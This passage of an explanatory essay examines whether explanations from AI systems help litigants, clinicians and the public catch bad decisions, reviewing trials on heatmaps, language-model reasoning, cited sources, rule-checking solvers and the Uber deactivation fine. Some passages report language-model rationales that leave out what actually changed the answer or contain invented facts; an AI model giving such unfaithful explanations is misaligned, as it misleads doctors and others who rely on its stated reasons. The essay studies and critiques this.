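In the second row, explanations spare 18 people a pointless appeal and show another 3 that the court made a mistake. In the third row, everyone becomes a quarter less likely to appeal, and 3 people who would have challenged a wrong ruling let it stand. Total appeals fall in both cases, so someone who measured only the total would conclude that the explanations had helped both times.

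The Dublin researchers' results fit either row. The press release mentions no version of the experiment with a false explanation, and none in which some participants had lost rightly and others wrongly. Without those comparisons, the results can't show whether people trust a true explanation more than an invented one, or whether explanations help them recognise a bad ruling. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues distinguish trust, trusting behaviour and trustworthiness. The experiment measured trust and, through the intention to appeal, something close to trusting behaviour, but it didn't measure whether the process deserved to be trusted.

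Participants were also only imagining the case, with no money or reputation at stake and no lawyer to tell them that the explanation made no sense. A real litigant would normally have the judge's reasons too, so a paragraph about the AI might make less difference to them than it did to participants, who were given no other reasons. Evidence from actual cases is missing. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of AI in the UK justice system, found no study of the effects on people whose legal matter had been triaged, advised on or decided with AI. The evaluations it found had looked at the people operating the systems.

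A better experiment would need four groups. Half the participants would lose a case they should have lost, and half would lose because the AI had confused two dates. In each half, some would receive an explanation that gave the real reason for the decision, and the rest would receive an equally polite one that gave a false reason. A true explanation should make the wrongly treated participants more likely to appeal than no explanation would, because they would see that the date was wrong. If a false explanation reduced the wrongly treated participants' intention to appeal as much as a true one did for those who had rightly lost, courts would have good reason to worry about the trust that explanations create.

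The nearest evidence on how litigants react to explanations comes from outside the courts. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people were persuaded by explanations of wrong answers. Unlike those people, a litigant was there when the events happened, so she can spot a false statement about what she did or when she did it. She is much less likely to spot a false statement about the law, or about which of several true facts decided her case.

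## Doctors shown explanations of an AI diagnosis

A doctor can use her training to check an AI diagnosis against the patient's X-ray and blood results, which puts her in a stronger position than a litigant reading a machine's account of the law. An explanation should help her do this. If the AI reports pneumonia because of a white patch in the left lung, she can look for the patch. This should make her more likely to accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees medical AI software, has called on developers to make a model's logic transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review it.

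Explanations that improve diagnosis could benefit many patients. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable more than half a million people a year in the United States. Doctors also fail to use good advice from AI. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which physicians scored 76% on written cases with a language model's help and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who didn't have it. Explanations could get doctors to follow more good advice by making all advice more convincing, but doctors would then accept more of the AI's mistakes too.

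### Heatmaps and written reasons

For X-rays and scans, the usual explanation is a heatmap, a layer of colour over the image that marks the areas that most influenced the model's result. It is a feature attribution in which the features are pixels instead of facts such as income and address. Some methods produce it by calculating how much the result would change if each pixel were slightly brighter or darker.

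A heatmap shows which part of an image the model responded to, but not which feature in that part. If the heatmap highlights the heart, the model may have responded to an enlarged heart, which suggests heart failure, or to a pacemaker, which shows only that the patient has had heart trouble before. A doctor who has already noticed the enlargement will probably assume that the model responded to it too.

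A language model's written rationale can name the enlarged heart, but it may leave out whatever changed the model's answer, as the cue tests showed, and the doctor can't see the omission in the text. This is more worrying because *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that correct answers from clinical models often had less faithful reasoning than incorrect ones. It compares the risk to a medical student who has memorised that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. The student may do well in exams and still fail a patient whose diagnosis depends on a subtle sign in a heart tracing. A doctor therefore can't treat a long run of correct diagnoses as evidence that the reasons were sound.

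### The Michigan trial

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether heatmaps would help clinicians notice a flawed model. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states between April 2022 and January 2023. Participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) had caused each patient's condition.

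Everyone began with two cases without AI, which gave the researchers a baseline. Six cases with AI predictions followed, and a ninth came with advice from an imaginary colleague. In three of the six AI cases, the model made its standard predictions. In the other three, it had a deliberate bias. The trial's registry entry, University of Michigan's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, describes three versions of this bias, and each participant met only one of them:

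- The model always gave a high likelihood of pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older.
- The model always gave a high likelihood of heart failure if the patient's body mass index was 30 or more.
- The model always gave a high likelihood of COPD if someone had applied a certain filter to the X-ray.

The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see heatmaps with the AI's predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. The heatmaps for the biased models pointed to irrelevant parts of the image. Malcom and Smith give the example of low bone density in patients over 80, which a model could use to tell who is old because bones thin with age.

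| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from baseline, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | – |
| Standard AI | 75.9% | up 2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard AI with heatmap | 77.4% | up 4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased AI | 61.7% | down 11.3 points (7.2 to 15.5) |
| Biased AI with heatmap | 63.9% | down 9.1 points (4.9 to 13.2) |

The biased models made clinicians' diagnoses much less accurate, and the heatmaps recovered little of that accuracy. Jabbour and colleagues estimated that the heatmaps raised accuracy by 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have helped a fair amount, had no effect or done slight harm. Most of the lost accuracy came from clinicians diagnosing conditions that the patients did not have, as expected, since the biased models always erred in that direction.

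The researchers had expected the heatmaps to work. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, that the team had chosen explanations it considered obvious, in which the model focused entirely on areas unrelated to the illness. Unlike the car-hire letter, these heatmaps pointed towards the flaw, but clinicians still followed the model. A doctor who sees colour over the ribs might find it easier to conclude that heatmaps are a bit imprecise than to work out that the model is using the bones, that bones reveal age, and that the model may be predicting pneumonia from age alone.

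The trial was a web survey with no real patients, and its participants were younger than the average clinician. Radiologists might have understood the heatmaps better, but they would not necessarily have gained much from them. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was too small to distinguish from chance.

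### When more trust helps

Suppose doctors working alone correctly diagnose 75 of 100 patients, and do equally well whether or not the AI is right about a patient. They accept the AI's diagnosis 60% of the time and otherwise use their own. The AI is right about 80 of the 100 patients. Doctors accept 48 of these correct diagnoses, and their own judgment is right for 24 of the other 32 patients. They also accept 12 of the AI's 20 errors and correctly diagnose 6 of the remaining 8 patients. In total, 78 patients receive a correct diagnosis.

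If an added explanation makes all the advice more convincing, so that doctors accept 80% of it whether it is right or wrong, the total number of correct diagnoses rises to 79. But doctors now correctly diagnose only 3 of the 20 patients the AI got wrong, down from 6. A hospital that looked only at the total would miss this decline and call the explanation a success.

The same explanation does harm if the AI is worse than the doctors. An AI that moves to a hospital with different patients might be right about only 60 in 100. Raising acceptance from 60% to 80% then reduces the total from 66 to 63. The general rule is:

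> Share of correct diagnoses = a × p + (1 − a) × d

Here a is the share of advice that doctors accept, p is the AI's accuracy and d is the doctors' own accuracy. Raising a helps if p is greater than d and harms if p is less than d. Whether the explanation is true makes no difference, because doctors in this example respond only to how convincing it is.

An effective explanation must change which advice doctors accept. The last row of the table shows a hypothetical case in which doctors accept 80% of the correct advice but only 40% of the wrong advice.

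| Advice that doctors accept | AI right about 80 in 100 | AI right about 60 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of all advice | 78 correct, including 6 of the AI's 20 errors | 66 correct, including 12 of the AI's 40 errors |
| 80% of all advice | 79 correct, including 3 | 63 correct, including 6 |
| 80% of correct and 40% of wrong advice | 85 correct, including 9 | 75 correct, including 18 |

A trial can tell these kinds of explanation apart only if some of the advice in it is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found a benefit from explanations but tested only correct advice, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. When all the advice is correct, anything that makes doctors trust it more will improve their score.

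The example makes doctors look too reliable, since a patient who confuses the AI may well confuse them too. It may also understate how readily they accept bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A hospital would probably not tolerate such frequent errors, but the result shows how strongly wrong suggestions can sway doctors, an effect that an explanation would have to counteract.

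### Radiologists who read GPT-4's reasoning

The Michigan heatmaps predate language models that could give doctors written reasons. Spitzer and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases from a medical journal's picture quiz, each with a short description and a CT or MRI scan. One group had no AI. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, step-by-step reasoning that led to a diagnosis, or a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the advice.

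The radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning scored highest, 12.2 percentage points above those without AI, 7.2 above those who saw only a diagnosis and 9.7 above those who saw the list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct a model's errors.

The study's own figures on wrong advice give this conclusion little support. Radiologists adopted 30.4% of the wrong diagnoses that came with reasoning. Without reasoning, they adopted 25.0% when the model's brief comments were correct and 30.6% when they weren't. The reasoning seems to have helped in other ways. GPT-4 was right about 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and about 15 when it didn't, so the radiologists who saw its reasoning had better advice. They also accepted correct diagnoses slightly more often. Because GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists,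 trusting it more was bound to improve their accuracy.

Spitzer and colleagues checked for this by keeping only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. Among these cases, the reasoning no longer had a significant effect. They argue, reasonably, that the check removed the cases in which AI support made the most difference. The evidence on wrong advice is limited because it comes from 23 radiologists and four mistaken diagnoses.

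The list of five diagnoses did worst of the three formats. When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists adopted it between 63% and 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so a doctor stops thinking of others. These results give reason to doubt Herrewijnen and colleagues' hope that professionals will treat a model's reasons as arguments to weigh. The trial did not test a list with evidence for and against each diagnosis, which might work better.

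### Wrong reasons that look right

Doctors reject bad reasoning when they notice it. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians dismissed one system's reasoning in 50 cases because it was circular or contained invented facts, and in 49 of them they declined to rank its answer first. They still trusted 23.9% of that system's wrong outputs and 27.4% of a competing system's. A written explanation can therefore protect a patient when the mistake shows in the text, but a wrong diagnosis remains dangerous when its explanation has no obvious flaws.

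In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested CORA, a system they built to answer questions about skin disease and cite guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians answered 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing CORA's answer and its sources. They also judged whether each source supported the answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing CORA's answers, they corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

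The citations mattered a great deal to whether physicians changed their minds:

| Situation | No source seemed to support CORA | A source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

Trusting a supported answer was generally sensible. When most of the physicians who rated an answer saw support for it, CORA was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they saw none. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up a correct diagnosis in 15 of 23 cases. This is a small sample, and the misleading citations were not assigned at random, so those questions may have been harder. Even so, checking sources carefully seems to give doctors little protection when a source appears to support the wrong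 answer.

Even flawed explanations can also make doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites research by Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that physicians were more likely to agree with the diagnoses presented when a language model explained them, although the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

Wrong AI advice can still mislead doctors who have been trained to evaluate it. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, diagnosed six written cases with the option of consulting ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that this group scored 73.3%, compared with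 84.9% for the group with error-free advice. About 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI and none that saw diagnoses without reasons, so it measures the harm of wrong advice but can't show how much of that harm came from the explanations.

### The case for testing instead

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that hospitals should stop expecting explanations to earn trust, make decisions transparent and reduce bias. They doubt that current methods can do any of this when a doctor has to decide about one patient. They would rather have developers and hospitals test a model rigorously, including on patients from places that did not supply its training data. In the same way, doctors already prescribe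 some drugs because trials show that they work, even though nobody fully understands how.

In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, Babic and Cohen (2023) object to post-hoc explanations because they are produced after the fact and are neither unique nor sincere. Bordt and colleagues had made a similar case about loans. Babic and Cohen add that a doctor can't safely plan around one explanation when others fit the model equally well, and that nobody can judge whether a diagnosis deserves blame or praise without knowing the actual reason for it.

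They think that interpretable models give real reasons, but warn that these models may be less accurate, and they advise facing that trade-off openly. Suppose an opaque model finds 90 tumours out of 100 and an interpretable one finds 85. Attaching heatmaps to the opaque model doesn't make it interpretable, and may hide that the hospital has chosen accuracy over interpretability. *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, a 2021 article by Babic, Cohen and two colleagues, adds that a legal duty to explain black-box models would in practice be a duty to supply post-hoc explanations. According to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, the four call the result "ersatz understanding" because it gives doctors a false impression that they understand the model better.

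Ghassemi and colleagues rely on testing, while Babic and Cohen mainly want an honest choice between kinds of model. But a hospital can't make that choice without measuring each model's accuracy, so both positions depend on tests.

A doctor can also be shown an AI's test results at the moment of decision. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light that rated each recommendation, based on the judgments of three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The trial shows that doctors can use a warning that gives no reasons, but it doesn't settle the dispute,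 because it combined two kinds of cue and compared neither with an explanation.

### What testing may miss

Other researchers think the critics go too far. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) defend the field against doubts about its reliability. The most practical defence is that explanations can expose shortcuts, patterns that predict the answer in the training data but are unrelated to the illness. Jenna Wiens, one of the Michigan researchers, gives the example of records in which doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women. A model trained on them could learn that being female means a lower risk.

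An ordinary accuracy test can miss a shortcut. Suppose a hospital tries the biased pneumonia model on 1,000 patients, of whom 40 are over 80 and do not have pneumonia. The model raises 40 false alarms, which lowers its overall accuracy by at most 4 points. A tester would see the problem if she separated the results by age, but she would have to think of doing so. Repeatedly finding colour on the ribs in a few hundred heatmaps would give her a reason to check age. Heatmaps might be less useful for detecting the X-ray filter, since a filter changes the whole image. In Wiens's example, the test data could contain the same wrong diagnoses as the training data, and the test would then count the model's misdiagnoses of women as correct.

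Ghassemi agrees with much of this. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an account of her talk, reports her view that explanations can and should help people audit AI systems and catch their flaws and biases. The disagreement is therefore mostly about who should read the explanations. A tester can compare hundreds of them before the hospital uses the model, whereas each Michigan clinician saw three biased cases among ordinary ones. The trial is good evidence against relying on doctors at the bedside to find shortcuts, but it provides little evidence about what a tester could find.

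The argument from consent is weaker. A woman deciding whether to have an operation may want to know why her doctor believes she has a tumour. If she learns that the AI relied on a shadow near an old injury, she can say how she got the injury. Knowing only that the model is right about 90% of patients wouldn't prompt her to do that. But a false explanation would give her a false reason to agree, and she might agree more readily just because she was given an explanation, as the losing litigants in the Dublin experiment seemed to do. Her doctor can often justify the operation with evidence that doesn't depend on how the AI works, such as the scan and a biopsy. The need for consent therefore supports requiring the doctor to have such evidence, but it is a poor reason to attach a heatmap to the diagnosis.

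Explanations may be most valuable for unusual patients. Testing shows how often a model is right about people like those in the test, which may not have included anyone like the patient being diagnosed. Suppose a patient had his left lung removed years ago and the AI's explanation refers to a collapsed left lung. A doctor who knows his history can dismiss the advice at once. Given only the diagnosis, she might not realise that the model had misread the X-ray.

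A false statement about the patient in an explanation is a good reason to distrust the diagnosis, but a true one doesn't show that the model has handled an unusual case properly. The model might still have misread the man's missing lung even if its rationale had correctly mentioned his fever. Doctors would need to use explanations to find mistakes without being much reassured when they find none, which the physicians who used CORA failed to do.

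*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that lists of possible diagnoses from language models helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood disorders, but did not help specialists. Biased responses from the models removed much of that benefit, and additional step-by-step reasoning did not restore it. A junior doctor unsure about a blood result would probably do better to ask a haematologist than to ask the model for more reasons.

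## Proposals for making machine-made reasons checkable

A doctor can check a machine's explanation against the patient's condition, but most people who receive a machine's reasons have nothing to check them against. Four proposals would let someone check. An institution could make its decisions with a model that people can read, use a computer to check its letters against the rules, give a member of staff the power to overturn the machine's decisions, or explain and test the whole system in public.

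### Deciding with a model people can read

Cynthia Rudin, one of the researchers who tried to reconstruct COMPAS, opposes post-hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions. As Kaur, Nori and colleagues summarise her objection in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), these explanations may not represent the model's behaviour faithfully. The COMPAS example showed that an imitation can match nearly all of a model's scores and still misstate their causes. If a simple formula gave the same answer as a bank's model on every possible application, the bank could use the formula instead.

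An interpretable model avoids this problem because people can read the same formula that produces the decision. The woman whose bank blamed a change of employer could have checked the points table and seen that it had no row for employment history. But a readable score can still use unreasonable criteria, and it doesn't help if her case was decided using another score, as the SCHUFA reform showed.

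Rudin's critics usually argue that simple models predict less well. Whether they do seems to depend on the data. Kaur and colleagues trained two models to predict from US census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. The interpretable model had an accuracy of 90.7% and the opaque one 90.4%. A formula with two inputs also did nearly as well as COMPAS. According to MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020), simple models can match opaque ones on tables of statistics, but developers working with images or text have to use opaque networks. SCHUFA's move to 12 criteria this year fits that pattern. The change doesn't show how much accuracy the bureau lost, if any, but lenders will eventually find out from their losses on bad loans.

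Small losses of accuracy can also matter. A lender that decides 200,000 applications a year and loses half a percentage point of accuracy gets 1,000 more of them wrong. Some applicants would offset part of this loss by spotting errors they could not have found in an opaque score. Nobody can say in general which effect is larger, so a lender would have to measure both on its own applications.

Many of the newer uses involve text, such as a study plan or a clerk's note, which a points table cannot process. A car-hire firm could have a language model copy the licence date, age and address from the file into a form, then apply a points table to the form alone. A clerk's note about an earlier refusal could then affect the decision only if it led the model to fill in the form wrongly. The model might also misread the licence date, but the customer could see the wrong date on the form and correct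 it.

### A spike at the age of 38

Kaur and colleagues tested whether professionals notice faults when they have tools for looking inside a model. They planted several faults in the census data. For example, they changed the recorded age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, so the model learned that people of that age were unusually likely to be well paid. Eleven data scientists at a large technology company then explored the data and a model trained on it. Six had an interpretable model that gives each input its own curve and adds up the results, and the other five had an opaque model with SHAP charts.

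| Planted fault | Data scientists who noticed, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Age set to 38 for a tenth of the high earners | 4 |
| Education included twice, in different forms | 3 |
| Weekly working hours sorted into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| The same kind of government job listed under three names | 1 |

They nevertheless rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One user of the interpretable model saw the spike and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

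In a follow-up survey of 197 practitioners, some saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the labels so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. People with the interpretable model read their charts more accurately and with less effort than people with SHAP, and the rearranged charts made them more suspicious of the model, which supports Rudin's argument. But about two thirds of all participants still rated the model fit for use, and the rearranged labels made no significant difference to that rating. Some participants invented explanations for the rearranged charts. One, looking at a SHAP chart, explained why being white and married to a civilian would naturally indicate a high income.

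An earlier experiment that Kaur and colleagues cite found that too much transparency can lead people to follow a model when it is wrong, because it gives them more information than they can take in.

These participants had no stake in the result. A woman of 39 who had been refused a loan would study the age curve more closely, especially once she saw that she would have passed a year earlier. One survey participant did ask "what the heck is happening with the 37/38 year olds?" An interpretable model lets people ask such questions, but an institution that publishes one still needs someone with a reason to ask them.

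### One rule and one letter

Where a written law governs the decision, a computer could compare each letter with the law before the agency posts it. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, built a check of this kind for CalFresh, California's food assistance program. It works in four steps:

1. The researchers split the state's regulations into separate provisions. A language model, OpenAI's o1, translated each one into a logical rule, which they stored with its section number.
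2. The same model translated the reasoning in the agency's letter into the same vocabulary.
3. The researchers added the facts of the case, such as income and household size.
4. A solver, which is a program that works out whether a set of statements can all be true together, looked for contradictions. When it found one, it listed the provisions involved.

They took their cases from a public register of appeals. One concerned a man in San Diego who lived alone and worked 14 hours a week at a Target store. His wages came to $728.11 a month and his unemployment benefit to $1,950.30. The county stopped his food assistance in July 2020, writing that his gross income of $2,678.41 a month was over the limit for a household of one, though without giving the figure. In simplified form, the solver received this:

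Under Section 63-409.111, a household is not eligible if its income is over the limit, and the letter states the same rule. The household's income is $2,678.41 and the limit is $2,082, so the decision is that it is not eligible.

All four lines can be true together, so the letter passed. The researchers then changed the last line to "eligible". The rule and the facts now required a refusal, but the decision was an approval, so the solver reported a contradiction and cited section 63-409.111.

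One test ran a solver on each of 50 cases twice, once with the real decision and once with the decision reversed. The solver gave the right answer about 98% of the time. It was less precise in identifying which provisions were involved, especially in cases about income.

The result is less impressive than it looks because the faulty examples were so easy. They included errors no benefits office would make, such as telling people they were approved because their income was too high. Errors in real letters include citing an outdated limit, misreading a payslip or leaving out a second reason, and Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla did not test such mistakes. They chose cases that rested on a single provision and describe the work as a proof of concept.

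With only the four lines above, the solver would even accept a wrongful refusal. If the man's income were $500, "not eligible" would contradict nothing, because the rule covers only people over the limit. To catch the mistake, the solver would need either the letter's claim as a separate fact ("income is over the limit"), which the $500 income contradicts, or a rule that anyone who passes every test must receive the benefit. Reversing a correct refusal doesn't test whether the solver can catch a wrongful one.

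Somebody also has to choose the right income limit. The county had compared the man's income with $1,354, the ordinary limit for one person. The researchers gave the solver $2,082, a higher limit for households with a special status. His income was over both limits, so the choice didn't affect his result, but it would have decided the case for someone with an income of $1,700.

At his hearing, the man didn't dispute the figures. He testified that he had been told his unemployment benefit would not count. Without it, his income was far below either limit, so the only point that mattered to him was whether the benefit counted, and the letter as quoted didn't mention it. A letter can pass the check and still omit the point the reader needs to dispute. It can also pass without recourse validity, by giving only one of two reasons that were each sufficient for the refusal.

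### A lawful reason and the real one

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla designed their check to work whether a model, a fixed set of rules or a caseworker made the decision. That makes it widely usable, but it also means the check can't detect an unfaithful explanation. Suppose a benefits office uses software to choose which files to review, and the software mostly picks people with foreign surnames. Staff then review those files and stop payments to anyone over the income limit. The letters all give a true and lawful reason, so they pass the check. None of them mentions the surname, although neighbours with the same income and a different surname still get their money.

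The solver therefore tests the justification for a decision, and this is still useful. Given Judge Twala's definition of income, it could have rejected "Alternative income source identified" as a reason for refusing a woman because of a single gift from her brother.

Language models also can't translate every law into rules like these. Regulations contain phrases that call for judgment, and Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla accept that their rules leave such provisions incomplete. Because they use one model, o1, for both translations, there is also a risk of repeated errors. If o1 mistranslates a term in the same way in the regulation and the letter, the two translations will agree even though both are wrong.

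### Letting a language model choose only the words

An agency can make the lawful reason for a decision the same as the real one by having a rule program make the decision and using the language model only for conversation. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (Chalkidis, Hershcovich and colleagues, 2026) describes a Danish design of this kind. The language model turns a citizen's question into a form the program can process, the program works out the answer from encoded rules, and the model puts the answer into ordinary language.

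One of their examples is a 21-page guideline on grants for students with disabilities. If the agency asks a student for more medical information, it must set a deadline, and she may ask for more time. If she neither sends the information nor asks for more time, the agency decides from the documents it already has, which often means a refusal. This warning is on page 14. The researchers encode the steps as a diagram in which each box is an action and the links show what must come first and what must follow. When the caseworker asks for the information, the program marks "Decide deadline" as an outstanding duty, then starts a timer once the date is set. A student who asks a chatbot whether she has to send the doctor's letter could then get an answer based on the state of her own case.

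This design would stop the model from inventing a reason, as long as it sticks to what the program gives it. The model can still make errors when it interprets the student's question and when it reports the program's answer. It may misunderstand the question, and the program will then correctly answer a different one. Or the program may record that she missed the deadline and that her documents did not prove a disability, but the model may mention only the documents. She might then spend weeks collecting better evidence for an application that will fail again if she misses the next deadline.

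The agency could catch that omission with a version of the California check. Software would list the reasons in the letter and compare them with those in the program's record, instead of with the law. The agency would send back any letter with a missing or extra reason. Because the record comes from the program that made the decision, this would test whether the letter was faithful.

Arunkumar's benefit letters provide some evidence for this division of labour, since the models did best when a program had worked out the reasons for them. The Danish researchers have a working prototype for Covid-19 guidance, and Danish public bodies already manage some cases with diagrams of this type. But encoding the rules takes people a great deal of work, and a mistake in the encoding will appear in every decision and letter and look entirely consistent.

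### The drivers Uber deactivated

The third proposal is to have a person review a machine's decision before it takes effect, because some decisions don't follow from written rules, or follow from rules that somebody ought to question. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for making decisions without human involvement.

The case began in 2020, when a human rights association complained to the French data protection authority on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. It examined the years 2018 to 2022, when Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the software looked for behaviour such as taking unnecessary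 detours that raised the fare and accepting trips without meaning to complete them. Low customer ratings could also lead to a suspension, and persistently low ratings to permanent removal.

The GDPR allows a company to score its drivers and to remove them, but it restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect a person. The authority found that nobody at Uber had been involved in these decisions, that drivers lost their income from the platform as soon as the software acted, and that Uber had not properly told drivers about the automated decisions. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human should have reviewed the decisions first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026).

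Uber disputes much of this. It told Reuters that the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent removals. It also called the fine disproportionate because it had removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out the fraud suspensions and the other years. It also suggests that review was feasible, since 126 cases a year is about ten a month. The authority based the fine on Uber's turnover, not the number of drivers. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) puts the fine at about 1.85% of worldwide turnover in 2025, below the 4% maximum, and reports the authority's statement that Uber has since stopped the practice.

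According to the legal site Mondaq, Uber has appealed, arguing partly that it had changed its practices before the ruling. The appeal was still open in early November, when Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) discussed the case. A court may still reduce or cancel the fine.

### A reviewer who can say no

The outcome of the dispute may depend on what counts as human review. According to Mondaq, the authority held that such review must be effective and able to change the outcome, and that Uber's was not. PPC Land reports that the authority's 2025 draft guidance similarly requires reviewers to have real power to overrule the software and to use it when a case calls for it.

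Such a reviewer can catch a mistake that no explanation of the software's decision would reveal. Suppose Uber's software suspends a driver and the notice gives a detour as the reason. The explanation is faithful, since the detour did trigger the suspension. But the police had closed the direct road that evening, and the closure wasn't in the software's data. The reviewer has to hear about it from the driver and have the power to lift the suspension.

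The timing of the review also matters. British law allows more automated decisions than EU law does, but Mills & Reeve note that a company relying on its legitimate interests to make them must offer people a way to get a human review. A driver whose suspension is overturned after three weeks has still lost three weeks' income. Verdier wanted a person to review the case before any suspension, which protects drivers better but also lets a dishonest driver keep working until the review is done. A company might reasonably suspend drivers at once for suspected violence but wait for a human review before suspending them over detours.

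The fine is poor evidence that review works, because the authority imposed it for a lack of review. The evidence from doctors is discouraging, since clinicians in the Michigan trial could overrule the biased model but still did worse with its advice than without it. A reviewer of driver suspensions who sees only the software's decision and a list of detours has less information than those clinicians had.

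A low reversal rate doesn't show whether reviewers are doing their job. If they lift 1 in 200 of the suspensions imposed by a company's software, the software may nearly always be right, or the reviewers may nearly always agree with it even when it is wrong. The company could find out by adding to the queue 50 old cases in which it knows the software was wrong. If the reviewers reverse 45 of them, they are reading the files, but if they reverse only five, they are signing off on decisions with very little review.

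The law may also change, because the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to rewrite the article the fine is based on. PPC Land reports that the proposal would let companies leave some decisions to software alone even where a human could have made them. People also don't always use the protection they have. In a survey by the Dutch authority, nearly two in five did not know that they had a right to human intervention.

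### Reasons owed to the public

None of these checks would expose the office that reviews only people with foreign surnames unless somebody looked at many cases together. The philosopher Seth Lazar gives a reason to start with that kind of review in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*. He thinks that institutions owe explanations primarily to the whole political community, while most writers on the subject think they owe them mainly to the people they make decisions about.

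Lazar's argument starts from the power held by whoever runs a system that allocates benefits or informs bail decisions. They can shape other people's lives without those people being able to do the same in return. Lazar argues that even if the results are good, the powerful must follow proper procedures and must have a right to their power, which comes from the public's authorisation. The public must be able to tell whether both conditions are met, and it can't do so unless the powerful can explain how they decide.

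Lazar imagines a town that secretly picks 1,000 residents at random to enforce its litter laws and keeps no record of their names. One of them orders a passer-by to pick up a bottle. She cannot prove that she is an officer, and the passer-by has no other way to check. Lazar concludes that the town tried to give her authority and failed. In his view, the legitimacy of power depends partly on whether the public can recognise it as legitimate.

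An institution must therefore be able to explain a decision when somebody asks, but it need not explain every decision. It may answer by explaining the system that makes the decisions. A reasonably competent citizen should be able to learn which rules the system applies, what data it uses and who authorised it. Lazar also wants to know whether the system treats similar people alike and whether a trivial change in the data would reverse a result. The institution has to run tests to answer these two questions.

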